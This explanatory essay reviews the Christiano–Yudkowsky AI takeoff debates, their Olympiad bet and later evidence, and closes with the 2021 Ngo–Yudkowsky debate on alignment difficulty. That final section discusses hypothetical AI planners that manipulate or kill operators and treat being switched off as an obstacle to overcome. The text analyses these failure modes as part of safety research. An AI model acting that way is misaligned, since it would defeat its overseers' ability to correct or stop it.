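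Alexander doubted the comparison to a nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons escape or get absorbed, but an AI does not lose an improvement it has already made, so any AI that can reliably improve itself is above the threshold in some sense. The pace then depends on how long each improvement takes. He imagined an immortal Elon Musk with an editable brain who needs a year to raise his IQ by one point. The next point might take longer, because he has already found the easiest improvement, or less time, because he is now a little smarter. An explosion requires the second effect to outweigh the first, and the comparison gives no reason to think it will.

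Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that Christiano assumed investors were better informed than they are. Borrowing from the investor Peter Thiel, he argued that technology often depends on secrets, things people could know but hardly anyone does. In Christiano's picture, nobody would spend a billion dollars on the path to AGI (AI with the general abilities of a person) before someone else had spent a hundred million on it. Yudkowsky said this described a world with much better institutions than ours. He pointed out that the Wright brothers flew while most of the money for transport went elsewhere, and argued that an AI field spending trillions could still overlook the approach that mattered.

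### How much had people invested?

Yudkowsky's favourite recent example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano thought he was exaggerating the jump, and a week later, with Ajeya Cotra taking part, he tried to measure it. In the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he first estimated that DeepMind was about five years ahead of its nearest competitors. He then used Elo points, a rating scale for game players. By DeepMind's figures, its best later program was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted some years for additional hardware and because such ratings exaggerate gains at the top, which left seven to nine. After thinking it over, he settled on about ten.

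Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked a flattering measure after the fact. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That removed the suspicion, but by Christiano's own estimate the jump was about twice as large as he had first conceded.

Christiano denied that AlphaGo was much evidence about AGI. Before DeepMind, individual programmers or small groups had written most Go programs, and a large company can jump ahead quickly in a field with almost no investment. He expected such jumps to become rarer and smaller as a field attracts money, and he expected enormous sums to go into AI long before it became overwhelmingly powerful. He estimated that spending on AI research was about $10 billion a year in 2021 and thought it would eventually reach trillions.

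The atomic bomb was harder for Christiano to reconcile with his view that progress is usually gradual. He called it close to the limit of what he found plausible, but pointed out that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports his side by giving a low base rate for large technological jumps, before considering reasons why AGI might be an exception.

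Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why ships and bridges should bear on the question. He argued that whether human-level scientific reasoning can be done by an algorithm that needs little compute is a fact about computer science, which a sudden jump in bridge length would not change. In the next part of the conversation, also by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman answered that the technologies people have already explored, including computing, turned out to consist of many small advances, so progress averages out when thousands of people contribute. He said AI could still bring very rapid growth by speeding up AI research, but a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment would be a separate and improbable coincidence.

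Shulman's argument is a good one against expecting a jump by default, but it is weaker against someone who thinks general intelligence is unlike the other technologies in the sample. Yudkowsky thought so, and said this was why he worried about AGI.

Cotra tried to reconcile the two accounts by comparing AI to aviation. In her analogy, Yudkowsky expected AGI to be like the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk, and saw everything in AI so far as like the history of travel before it. Christiano thought the equivalent sudden invention had already happened, perhaps in 2012 with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks. Commercial aircraft took decades of investment after the first flight, and in his view AI was in the middle of a similar period.

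In November, Christiano and Yudkowsky could test their explanations on EfficientZero, a new program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought it might falsify Christiano's view, because DeepMind had worked on the same problem. In their transcript, Yudkowsky cites an estimate that the best previous DeepMind method would have needed about four times as much play. Christiano replied that people had been improving on this benchmark quickly for about two years, perhaps fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain was not astonishing. He doubted that DeepMind had tried hard at it. If it had, he said, he would have given a similar-sized project only a 10 to 20 percent chance of making big progress.

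Yudkowsky complained that Christiano could excuse any jump by saying the field had been neglected. The complaint was fair about past jumps, since anyone can discover afterwards that a field was neglected. But Christiano also said in advance that he would be troubled by big, valuable applications coming from clever ideas in fields that few people were working on. He would have been surprised, for example, if the Atari paper had turned out to be the missing ingredient for useful robots.

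He also said that nobody could win by pointing to single surprises. If Christiano gives a jump a 10 percent chance in each of many fields and Yudkowsky gives it 20 percent, each jump is one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, who thought it twice as likely. Each field without a jump is only about 0.17 bits of evidence for Christiano, because his 90 percent is not much higher than Yudkowsky's 80. It therefore takes about six such fields to cancel one jump like AlphaGo. Scoring the two views would require counting the fields without jumps, and nobody in the conversation had a list of them.

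### Chimpanzees and humans

Both men thought the step from chimpanzees to humans was the most awkward example for Christiano's view, because chimpanzees share most of our biology but have had almost none of our effect on the planet. Alexander calculated how long a similar step would take in AI. Humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution, which is proportional to about one year of the history of AI since 1955.

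Christiano had replied in his essay that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science. If small changes would have made chimpanzees much better at it, there was no reason to expect evolution to have made them earlier, whereas AI companies would look for such changes and sell the results. Alexander compared evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years before hiring a sales department. Its sales would leap, but only because it had been neglecting something obvious.

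Yudkowsky accepted that people would be trying harder than evolution had, but he still thought the example showed something about intelligence in general, that a fairly small change to a brain can make it capable in a vast range of new areas. A commenter under Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* read Christiano's reply in a similar way, reasoning that if simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, they might do the same for neural networks.

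Cotra then asked Yudkowsky what would follow if the difference between chimpanzees and humans was mostly brain size. He said it would be "a pretty different world" and would affect his views on takeoff, because intelligence would then come from adding more of the same. Christiano thought the main difference was size, or more of what primates had already been getting.

Yudkowsky objected that large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than we can, and that elephants already have brains three or four times the weight of ours. If size were enough, some other animal should have developed human-like intelligence first. Christiano and Cotra answered that elephants have fewer synapses. Christiano added that birds are clever with tiny brains, so evolution clearly does not build every useful brain that an animal could support. Cotra suggested that intelligence may not have benefited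 most animals much, and asked whether anyone had calculated how quickly brains should have grown. Yudkowsky had no calculation ready, but he suggested looking for evidence, from the ages of mutations in brain genes, that selection had been changing much more than size.

One of the two men admitted that the answer to this question might change his mind, and biologists could study it without waiting for AGI. They argued some more about birds and then moved on.

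### Looking for something to bet on

Yudkowsky thought events since 2015 had supported his view. Christiano thought they had gone against it, and told Yudkowsky that he could not claim credit for surprising developments unless he said beforehand what he expected. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, preferably something related to AI.

Christiano expected income from Codex, OpenAI's newly released programming assistant, to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if it stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano also thought that world output would very probably grow 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve. Christiano would win a bet on this if the growth came, while Yudkowsky could collect only when the world ended. Cotra proposed betting on how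 many of a basket of performance measures would break their trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky would not predict breaks in particular benchmarks, partly because researchers work hard to raise benchmark scores.

Yudkowsky had also guessed how any negotiation over a bet would end. He would point to a trend, such as AI taking less and less time to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them, and Christiano would agree to bet on it continuing. Yudkowsky would protest that the trend supported his own view and that Christiano's view required the time to stay constant, and they would not bet. Each man thought his own view was the normal one and already fitted the facts, so both began their forecasts from the same graphs.

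Yudkowsky's view gave few predictions about the economy for another reason. He expected regulation and institutional inertia to keep AI from having much economic effect until it was powerful enough to ignore them. He thought a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when the world ended. Alexander wrote of the two views that "these worlds look the same until you are dead". Slow growth, disappointing products and smooth statistics all fitted Yudkowsky's view, and for the next few years they fitted Christiano's too.

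A statistic can also improve smoothly while what a machine can do changes suddenly. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the published conversations, showed that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard measure of how well a program predicts text. Another commenter, the writer Gwern Branwen, replied that nobody could have told from that trend which score would make a model useful. Christiano said he was equally happy to forecast income, jobs or anything else Yudkowsky wanted to measure, and that without a proposed measure he was sceptical of the objection.

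Cotra came closest to finding where Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. She and Christiano asked how long a given AI would need to reach foom without human help. Christiano imagined this time falling smoothly, by perhaps half each year. Two years is about 8,800 (roughly 2¹³) times as long as two hours, so at that rate about 13 years would separate an AI that needs two years from one that needs two hours. The slower AI would have finished long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year AI would come first, but not that it would come more than two years earlier.

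Cotra suggested that for early systems the time was infinite, because they would never get there. At some point it would become finite. Yudkowsky expected it to drop straight to a short time, while Christiano expected it to drop to a long one and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

Christiano also expected explosive growth. He thought AI's output would double about once a year until AI took over most of the research, then in six months, then in three. If every doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the takeover fit into a single year. He and Yudkowsky differed over how much warning the world would get beforehand. They eventually found one modest thing to bet on, which was when AI would succeed at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

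### How readers took it

Readers had already moved in both directions after Christiano's 2018 essay. One wrote that it had persuaded them that takeoff would be gradual, especially the argument about chimpanzees. Another moved towards expecting a fast takeoff because they had expected a better case from someone as able as Christiano. Christiano commented that people who already knew his views should move away from them about half the time after hearing his arguments.

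After the 2021 conversations, readers moved towards Yudkowsky. In a small survey that Alexander cites, the median answer went from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky). On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a slow takeoff by Christiano's test fell by about 4 percent, to 69 percent. If that means four percentage points, the change amounts to only about a quarter of a bit of evidence. The new forecast was also very close to Christiano's estimate of two-thirds.

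Alexander ended up closer to Christiano. Yudkowsky's view required a gap in which better technology brought no visible return until the returns suddenly became enormous, and Alexander thought this more specific claim needed more evidence. But he found the live debate "kind of disappointing" because the two men spent most of it trying to work out where they differed. He also admitted that he had not followed the discussion far enough to see how the Olympiad bet related to the rest. One reader who found the series long and hard to get through recommended a shorter exchange in the comments instead.

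### What has happened since

World output has not come close to doubling within four years, so Christiano's test is still unresolved. Some of his and Yudkowsky's smaller forecasts have been more useful as tests.

Christiano expected investment in AI to reach hundreds of billions of dollars and then trillions. Yudkowsky said the trillions scenario sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. According to *Tom's Hardware* (2026), Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before. This favours Christiano, though it is still short of trillions. He did worse on the chip-maker Nvidia, which he thought would lose its large markup and fall behind other companies that profit from AI. *Fortune* reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled to $96 billion. Revenue doesn't measure markup, but this figure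 gives little sign that rivals are catching up.

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, an AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later reduced some recent values by up to 20 percent, and its tasks are too short to measure the newest systems well. The trend has steepened without an obvious break, as Christiano would expect, but Yudkowsky never ruled out smooth trends before a sudden takeoff.

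Scores on individual benchmarks still jump. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games that people can solve, the best AI score rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. As with EfficientZero, Yudkowsky's side can point to the size of the jump, and Christiano's side can point to how new the benchmark was.

Laboratories' own figures on AI research are more informative, although outsiders cannot easily check them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude model "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In 2021 Christiano said that AI would automate AI research gradually, before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky replied that AI doing all of it sounded like something that happens after the end of the world. Partial automation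 is now under way, which supports Christiano's view. But a rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is more than four doublings, and fewer than two more would bring the figure to 100. The share cannot keep doubling, and the last tasks may be the hardest, but gradual automation can still be fast.

For the process to sustain itself, each improvement in AI must lead to another at least as large without a growing supply of people and money. That has not visibly happened. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, but that people still set its research priorities, and over half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human help. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, in work that MIT Sloan described the same month, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases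 by only 30 percent. Their estimate is only indirect evidence because it covers ordinary software rather than AI research, but it suggests that when one stage of the work speeds up, the other stages limit overall progress. Both men would have predicted this, Christiano because his measure of progress allowed for bottlenecks and Yudkowsky because he expected the economy to absorb AI badly.

Christiano and Yudkowsky's probabilities for a fast takeoff did not visibly converge during the conversations. Yudkowsky counted one graph as a tiny piece of evidence for Christiano's view, and Christiano doubled his estimate of AlphaGo's lead, but neither called these changes important to his overall view.

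Christiano and Yudkowsky made more progress on identifying their disagreement than on resolving it. By late September they had traced it to the shape of the time-to-foom curve, and in November Christiano agreed that his view depended on AGI coming from a part of the field where many people were already spending heavily. But they did not agree on any observation that would settle either question before AGI was close. The most promising candidate was a biological question, whether human intelligence came mainly from bigger brains, and they left it unresolved.

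An outside reader in 2021 had good reason to prefer Christiano's forecasts of investment, because he gave figures and Yudkowsky often declined to. That reader had much less basis for judging whether takeoff would be sudden, and the evidence as of 2026 is still the kind both men said they expected.

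## A bet on the mathematics Olympiad and what its result settled

Christiano and Yudkowsky's one bet was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Contestants get three problems and four and a half hours on each of two days, and a gold medal usually takes five complete solutions out of six. Christiano had been to the Olympiad in 2008. His first reaction in 2021 was that no AI would win gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky thought there was at least a one in six chance that one would.

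### The terms

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published both forecasts that February and offered a last chance to change them. He gave an 8 percent chance to an AI built before the contest winning gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 within the contestants' time limits. He gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, normally the sixth. Yudkowsky said "more than 16 percent" for gold, which Christiano took as exactly 16 after emailing him, and gave no figure for the hardest problem. A silver or bronze medal would earn Yudkowsky nothing, because Christiano thought those much more likely, at perhaps 20 percent.

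Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, meaning observers should double the odds they give his general view over Christiano's. The table shows how confident a reader who began 80 percent confident in Christiano should be after each result.

| Result | Christiano's forecast | Yudkowsky's forecast | Credit | The reader moves from 80 percent to |
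|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 1 bit to Yudkowsky | 67% |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | about 1/8 bit to Christiano | 81% |

Someone who is 80 percent confident in Christiano's view gives it odds of 4 to 1. Yudkowsky's forecast made gold twice as likely as Christiano's did, so a gold halves those odds to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If nobody wins gold, an outcome Christiano put at 92 percent and Yudkowsky at 84 percent, the odds rise only to about 4.4 to 1.

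So if Christiano lost the bet, this reader would still favour him by two to one. Yudkowsky would have to win four such bets on independent questions to lower the reader's confidence in Christiano to 20 percent. Both men also thought the informative result was unlikely, so the bet could be expected to settle even less than that. If Yudkowsky's 16 percent was correct, his average gain per bet was 0.16 × 1 minus 0.84 × 0.13, or about a twentieth of a bit. At that rate, accumulating four bits would take about eighty bets.

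If one man had given an event a 75 percent chance and the other 25 percent, the outcome would have provided 1.6 bits of evidence between their views either way. A reader had asked for a question closer to that, and Yudkowsky answered that he expected it to be very hard to find an event within five years on which he and Christiano were so far apart. Christiano was also uneasy about the bet, and would have preferred one in which Yudkowsky held the unusual opinion and Christiano's own forecast was closer to even.

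Some readers thought one bit was too large an update. One would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by only 1.05 after a gold, because neither man had put much effort into the question. That would move a reader who gave Christiano 80 percent to 79. Christiano mostly agreed. He moved his advice about doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much. The doubling is correct for the two forecasts as stated, but a few hours' thought about Olympiad problems is a poor sample of a person's view of AI, so the update on takeoff should be smaller.

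Another reader, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, thought the gap between 8 and 4 percent was far too small, because algebra software could probably already solve most Olympiad geometry problems once someone had translated them. In a year like 2015, when the five easiest problems all suited machines, a specialised program might score 35 points out of 42 and still be far from solving the sixth.

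### Gold in July 2025

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, though some took it days. The bet then depended on the 2025 contest. On the forecasting site Manifold, traders in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance of gold at only 45 percent at one point before the result was known.

Traders on Manifold had noticed that the two men had forecast slightly different events. Christiano's 8 percent was for an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky had written of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which might cover a system finished in the autumn and tested on the July problems. When a trader asked whether he would rule on hard cases, Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano would probably work out how the bet had settled. Christiano said that he would have put 10 percent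 on the looser version, and that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on it, "we just weren't predicting the same event".

Christiano also wrote out how he would decide whether to concede. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, but it had to submit a single answer to each problem, and partial solutions would not count. Its makers could not run a hundred systems and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If a system seemed to need enormous computing power and the company would not say how long it had run, he would assume it had broken the time limit.

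He needed few of these rules. Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems, for 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Olympiad officials graded Google's answers, and OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own. Both companies succeeded in July, so the dispute over the end of the year no longer mattered. The market closed as a yes after Christiano confirmed the result, according to a comment under his 2022 post. No AI solved the sixth problem, so his 4 percent forecast held up, but he got no credit for it because Yudkowsky had never given a number to compare it with.

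### How much the medal showed

Before the contest, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) to separate results that would make headlines from results that would be informative. Afterwards, its *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) put the gold medals mostly in the first group, relying on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team. An Olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Chen rated the five that the models solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth at 50, a level he had given to only two other problems since 2000.

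AI systems could already solve problems as hard as those five. In May a Google model had solved one from the American national competition that Chen rated at 30. The sixth was harder than anything an AI had solved. The contest therefore showed only that the new models could solve medium problems but not the very hardest, which was already known. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. The models had one submission each and produced five proofs without a logical gap. They wrote the proofs in ordinary language, so no program could check the reasoning for them.

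AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty in 2024 but won silver, while the 2025 models won gold without solving any problem rated above 25. Whether an AI crossed the line that Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on therefore depended partly on which problems the organisers chose.

But Epoch AI was comparing July 2025 with the previous spring, and the bet was a forecast from 2021. Compared with what was expected in 2021, it was already news that AI systems could solve medium Olympiad problems before the contest began. Christiano had said on Manifold, before the result, that public progress in AI mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also thought that an AI able to solve only the kinds of problem that suit machines would get lucky and win gold in 10 to 20 percent of years. Yudkowsky still deserves his bit of credit despite Epoch AI's argument, although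 some of it is due to luck in which problems were set.

The way the models won was probably more surprising than the medal. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, would win in an easy year. TheBayesian, a LessWrong user, wrote in the running notes *TheBayesian's Shortform* (2025) that Google's gold was unsurprising, since the previous year's specialised system might have won it on such easy problems. But TheBayesian was surprised that a general language model could do it in the way OpenAI described. The terms of the bet gave Yudkowsky the same credit for a win by either kind of system.

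### What Christiano had promised to conclude

In 2022 Christiano also wrote down how a gold would change his mind. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50. The second change is larger, at about 1.2 bits of evidence compared with one. Given his 8 percent forecast of a gold, these numbers imply that he thought a gold about 13 percent likely if a hard takeoff was coming and about 6 percent likely otherwise. He would also suspect that his forecasts were generally too confident, which was Yudkowsky's complaint.

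He had described this outcome in advance, saying that if an AI won gold in some of the years but could not solve the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction". That commits him to a probability of hard takeoff between 30 and 50 percent.

It is less clear why the medal should change Christiano's view of takeoff. In the same post he called the bet "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. He thought it was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in theorem proving, and about whether investors would put large sums into AI early, because theorem proving earns almost nothing. It also could not test the extrapolation of trends, because there was hardly any trend. These were the two men's main disagreements about takeoff, and Christiano's view had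 always allowed for jumps in neglected fields.

One reader commented that by this point they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". They recalled that people seemed to conflate two of Christiano's opinions, that powerful AI was far off and that takeoff would be smooth. The comment is fair. An early gold medal is decent evidence against the first opinion but much weaker evidence against the second, because a smooth trend can also be steep.

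Christiano's later account of his 8 percent weakens the link further. He had first estimated below 4 percent, then doubled the figure within a week after looking up old problems and medal thresholds, without any news about AI. He blamed the original mistake on people overestimating how hard their own specialities are, and on Yudkowsky having picked out the claim he most disagreed with. He suspected that wanting to stay consistent had then kept his final number down.

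### A bet on economic growth

The two men had looked for a bet closer to their dispute. Yudkowsky named three events that he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ends. Christiano did not expect the first, and he did not expect the second until after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI. He was willing to bet on fast growth, and suggested a 25 percent chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent before 2045. To let Yudkowsky collect before the world ended, he proposed paying out if growth jumped from under 10 percent one year to 50 percent the next, but he admitted that this arrangement was unsatisfying.

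In August 2026 a different group made a growth bet that avoids this difficulty. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which the parties agreed to on the social network X. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill staked a total of $60,000 that growth would explode, against $240,000 from Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll. The total is split into three bets between pairs. MacAskill will either lose $10,000 to Moll or win $40,000, which Moll would give to a charity working on AI safety or related risks.

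MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real output per person in the United States is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Measuring from the peak excludes recoveries from recessions. Suppose output per person is 100, falls to 90 in a recession and climbs to 104 a year later. It has grown by more than 15 percent in a year, but it is only 4 percent above the peak, so Moll's side would not have to pay.

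The parties will settle the bet using official figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. If the first figure released is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, they will wait for the bureau's third estimate. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The stakes rise with consumer prices. The money is not in escrow, so payment depends on the parties' honour, and a neutral arbiter would settle any dispute.

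At odds of 4 to 1, the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, and worth opposing for anyone who thinks it is lower. The document does not give anyone's probability, so a reader cannot calculate how much credit the winner will deserve. If MacAskill's probability is 30 percent and Moll's is 5 percent, a growth explosion would favour MacAskill by about 2.6 bits, but if their probabilities are 21 and 19 percent, it would favour him by almost nothing.

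By early 2034 the bet will have settled whether American output per person jumped as described. The result may not show why, because the winning condition doesn't mention AI, despite the title. It also would not show whether Christiano or Yudkowsky was right. A year of 15 percent growth could come at the start of a four-year doubling or just before a much sharper jump. If there is no such year, Moll wins, which would fit either an economy that absorbs AI slowly or Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth until a sudden end, provided that end came after the bet was settled.

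### What a bet can do for agreement

Preparing a bet can bring the bettors' probabilities closer before anything happens. Christiano raised his from below 4 percent to 8 after an evening with old Olympiad papers, which at least doubled his odds. That was about as much as the medal was later supposed to shift anyone's opinion of him. He also listed in advance how he would update on the result, which made it harder to explain away. Yudkowsky made no such list, and the terms didn't require him to change his view if he lost.

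Bets are less useful for identifying what divides two people, because they favor questions that resolve soon and that both sides can word in the same way. Christiano said that many questions bore on takeoff, but that he and Yudkowsky could not find one they disagreed on. The Olympiad gave them a clear test of something neither cared much about, and even then their wordings differed on what had to happen by when.

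Bets give outsiders a dated public record that neither side can revise. The record's value depends on the number of bets and how they were chosen, and Christiano wished for a larger portfolio. One bet, on a topic picked because the two men disagreed about it unusually sharply, is weak evidence. The growth bet is more relevant to the question funders and governments face, but they will have to make many of their decisions before 2034. Until then, they know only that Moll and MacAskill, who have both thought about the question, are on opposite sides of 20 percent.

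## Ngo, Shah and Yudkowsky on how hard alignment is, 2021

In September 2021, as he and Christiano were starting to argue about takeoff, Yudkowsky also debated Richard Ngo on whether anyone could use a very capable AI safely. They debated by text on Discord on the 5th, 8th and 14th, for around four hours each time with a break. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, moderated, and several other researchers read along and commented. After the first two sessions, Ngo summarised both sides in a shared document, Yudkowsky corrected the summaries phrase by phrase, and Soares added notes. MIRI then published the logs. According to the first log's opening note, the editors fixed typos, moved some messages and removed a few names but cut nothing of substance.

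This format should have made agreement easier than it was in 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky finished without agreeing on what Yudkowsky's argument was. A moderator could step in when the two men talked past each other, and Yudkowsky could see from the summaries within days how Ngo had understood him. Their views were also fairly close at the start. Ngo said at the outset that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs seemed very difficult. He asked far more questions than he made claims, and at one point offered to set aside his scepticism for a while and try to learn Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky began by hoping they could settle the question that day.

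Looking back in November, Yudkowsky thought he had often seemed to be dodging because he had come with points to make and Ngo had come with questions. He thought it would have looked better if both had first stated their positions.

### Whether a scientist needs goals

Yudkowsky expected that once somebody built an AGI that could scale to dangerous levels, there would be at best three months to two years in which only a few groups had one. After that, too many people would be able to destroy the world by turning up an AGI's intelligence. One of the first groups would therefore have to use its AI to prevent this, which he called a pivotal act. His stock example was building tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip developers use to train AI. He did not recommend doing this, but used it in place of a different act that he would not name, and to give an idea of how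 powerful the AI would have to be.

Ngo proposed having an AI do alignment research faster than people can, as a gentler act. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than designing nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo called this a crux for him. Much of the debate that followed was about whether an AI could be an excellent scientist without pursuing large goals in the world.

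Ngo thought an AI trained mainly to predict things and answer questions should become good at science well before it became good at seizing power. Evolution, by contrast, shaped human brains to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science. GPT-3 could already do some reasoning, though it barely had goals. He also suspected that people assume certain abilities belong together only because humans have them all.

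Yudkowsky agreed that this last mistake was possible. He said that someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. But he thought Ngo was making the opposite mistake. It is hard to build a system that drives red cars well but can't be adapted with a few changes to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common. Yudkowsky believed that doing difficult science and taking over the world overlap in a similar way. Natural selection rewarded early humans for chipping flint and outwitting their rivals, and humans later used the resulting brains to build nuclear reactors.

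They came closest to agreeing when they discussed mathematics. Yudkowsky thought an AI that combined an enormous number of memorised patterns with a deep search might prove theorems that people could not, without ever becoming a general planner. If a proof could save the world, he would make that the main line of research at once, but he knew of no proof that would.

Ngo then moved to science in general, and Yudkowsky asked him to predict why it would be more dangerous. Ngo guessed that it was because people have to judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a proof, and because science requires a lot of knowledge about the world. Yudkowsky accepted both reasons and described the second as a need to make up hypotheses about the real world, which requires the AI to model it. He added that many kinds of science involve designing experiments, which is already a search for actions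 that will have particular effects.

Ngo thought these were matters of degree. Reading a file of results from a particle collider is a long way from steering a body around a room. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It would reason very well for that long but forget what it was doing after a week, because its training never rewarded a long memory. Yudkowsky replied that Transformer-XL, a language model, had, as he recalled, trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold extension surprising. Yudkowsky said a hundredfold extension would not surprise him now, and Ngo said it would surprise him a little.

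### A planner for imaginary situations

In their second session, they discussed in detail the case of a system that writes plans for people to read but carries out none of them. Ngo noted that the visual cortex can identify a cat without choosing its answer to bring about any result, and asked why a planning system couldn't produce plans the same way.

Yudkowsky asked Ngo to predict his answer. Ngo guessed that it would be about training, where an AI rewarded for plans people like will learn to write plans people like, which may not be good plans. Yudkowsky shared that worry, but his main point was that even if the training worked and the AI wrote exactly the plans its makers wanted, each plan would still be a route through time to a chosen outcome. He used "consequentialist" for anything that selects what to do by its results, and said that a planner without this property would be like water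 that isn't wet. He also thought it mattered little who carried out the plan. If an AI designed a dangerous molecule, the result would be the same whether it sent the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or had a person retype it into an email.

Ngo then drew a finer distinction, using the example of a planner that is given a situation and a goal and returns a plan that would reach the goal in that situation. If nobody is in that situation, the plan is still consequentialist, because it would work if someone followed it there. But the planner is not trying to bring anything about in its actual situation.

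Yudkowsky conceded that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He saw three problems. First, training might not produce such a system, just as natural selection rewarded reproduction without producing animals that explicitly try to maximise it. Second, a plan that would kill or manipulate the people in the imaginary situation might also kill or manipulate the real people reading it. Third, somebody could type in a description of the actual world, which would turn the harmless planner into the dangerous one without any change to its internals. He told Ngo to meditate on this last point until he saw that the danger had always been in the planning.

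Soares remarked that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed there was a difference but thought it amounted to a single line of code.

Ngo next suggested that a plan has a part that solves the problem and a part that manipulates whoever carries it out. He accepted that the two parts have no sharp boundary, but asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99 percent of its time solving the problem and 1 percent on manipulation. Yudkowsky answered that 1 percent would be lethal in a system capable of designing nanotechnology. He said that, to be safe, such a system would have to think about killing its operators so rarely that it never finished the thought.

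Ngo also wondered about AIs that output only a short, high-level description of a plan. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. He argued that this program is safe because finding its plan took no intelligence. But if a short plan really would save the world and people have not already thought of it, the AI must have understood a great deal to find it, and he saw the danger in that understanding.

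Yudkowsky was right that the step from planner to agent is short. In 2023 programmers began putting chatbots inside simple loops of code that carried out whatever the chatbot proposed next. But many of those early agents soon lost track of what they were doing, as Ngo had expected of a system that nobody had trained to stay on task. A single line of code can turn a planner into an agent, but that doesn't show how often a capable planner's plans would include something harmful. Ngo was asking how often this would happen with systems somewhat better than people at research, while Yudkowsky answered about a system that could already design nanotechnology. Ngo noticed this and said they might mostly disagree about how far above human ability systems become dangerous.

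Four days later Soares restated Yudkowsky's argument without referring to what goes on inside the AI. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, then the two apples for four oranges, loses an orange each time round. A plan that works has to avoid defeating itself like this, so its parts must all push the same way, like the light in a laser. It must also stay on target when conditions change. An operator who switches the AI off or tries to change its goal is another obstacle to such a plan. Its makers therefore want an odd kind of plan, one that overcomes every obstacle except those they put in its way.

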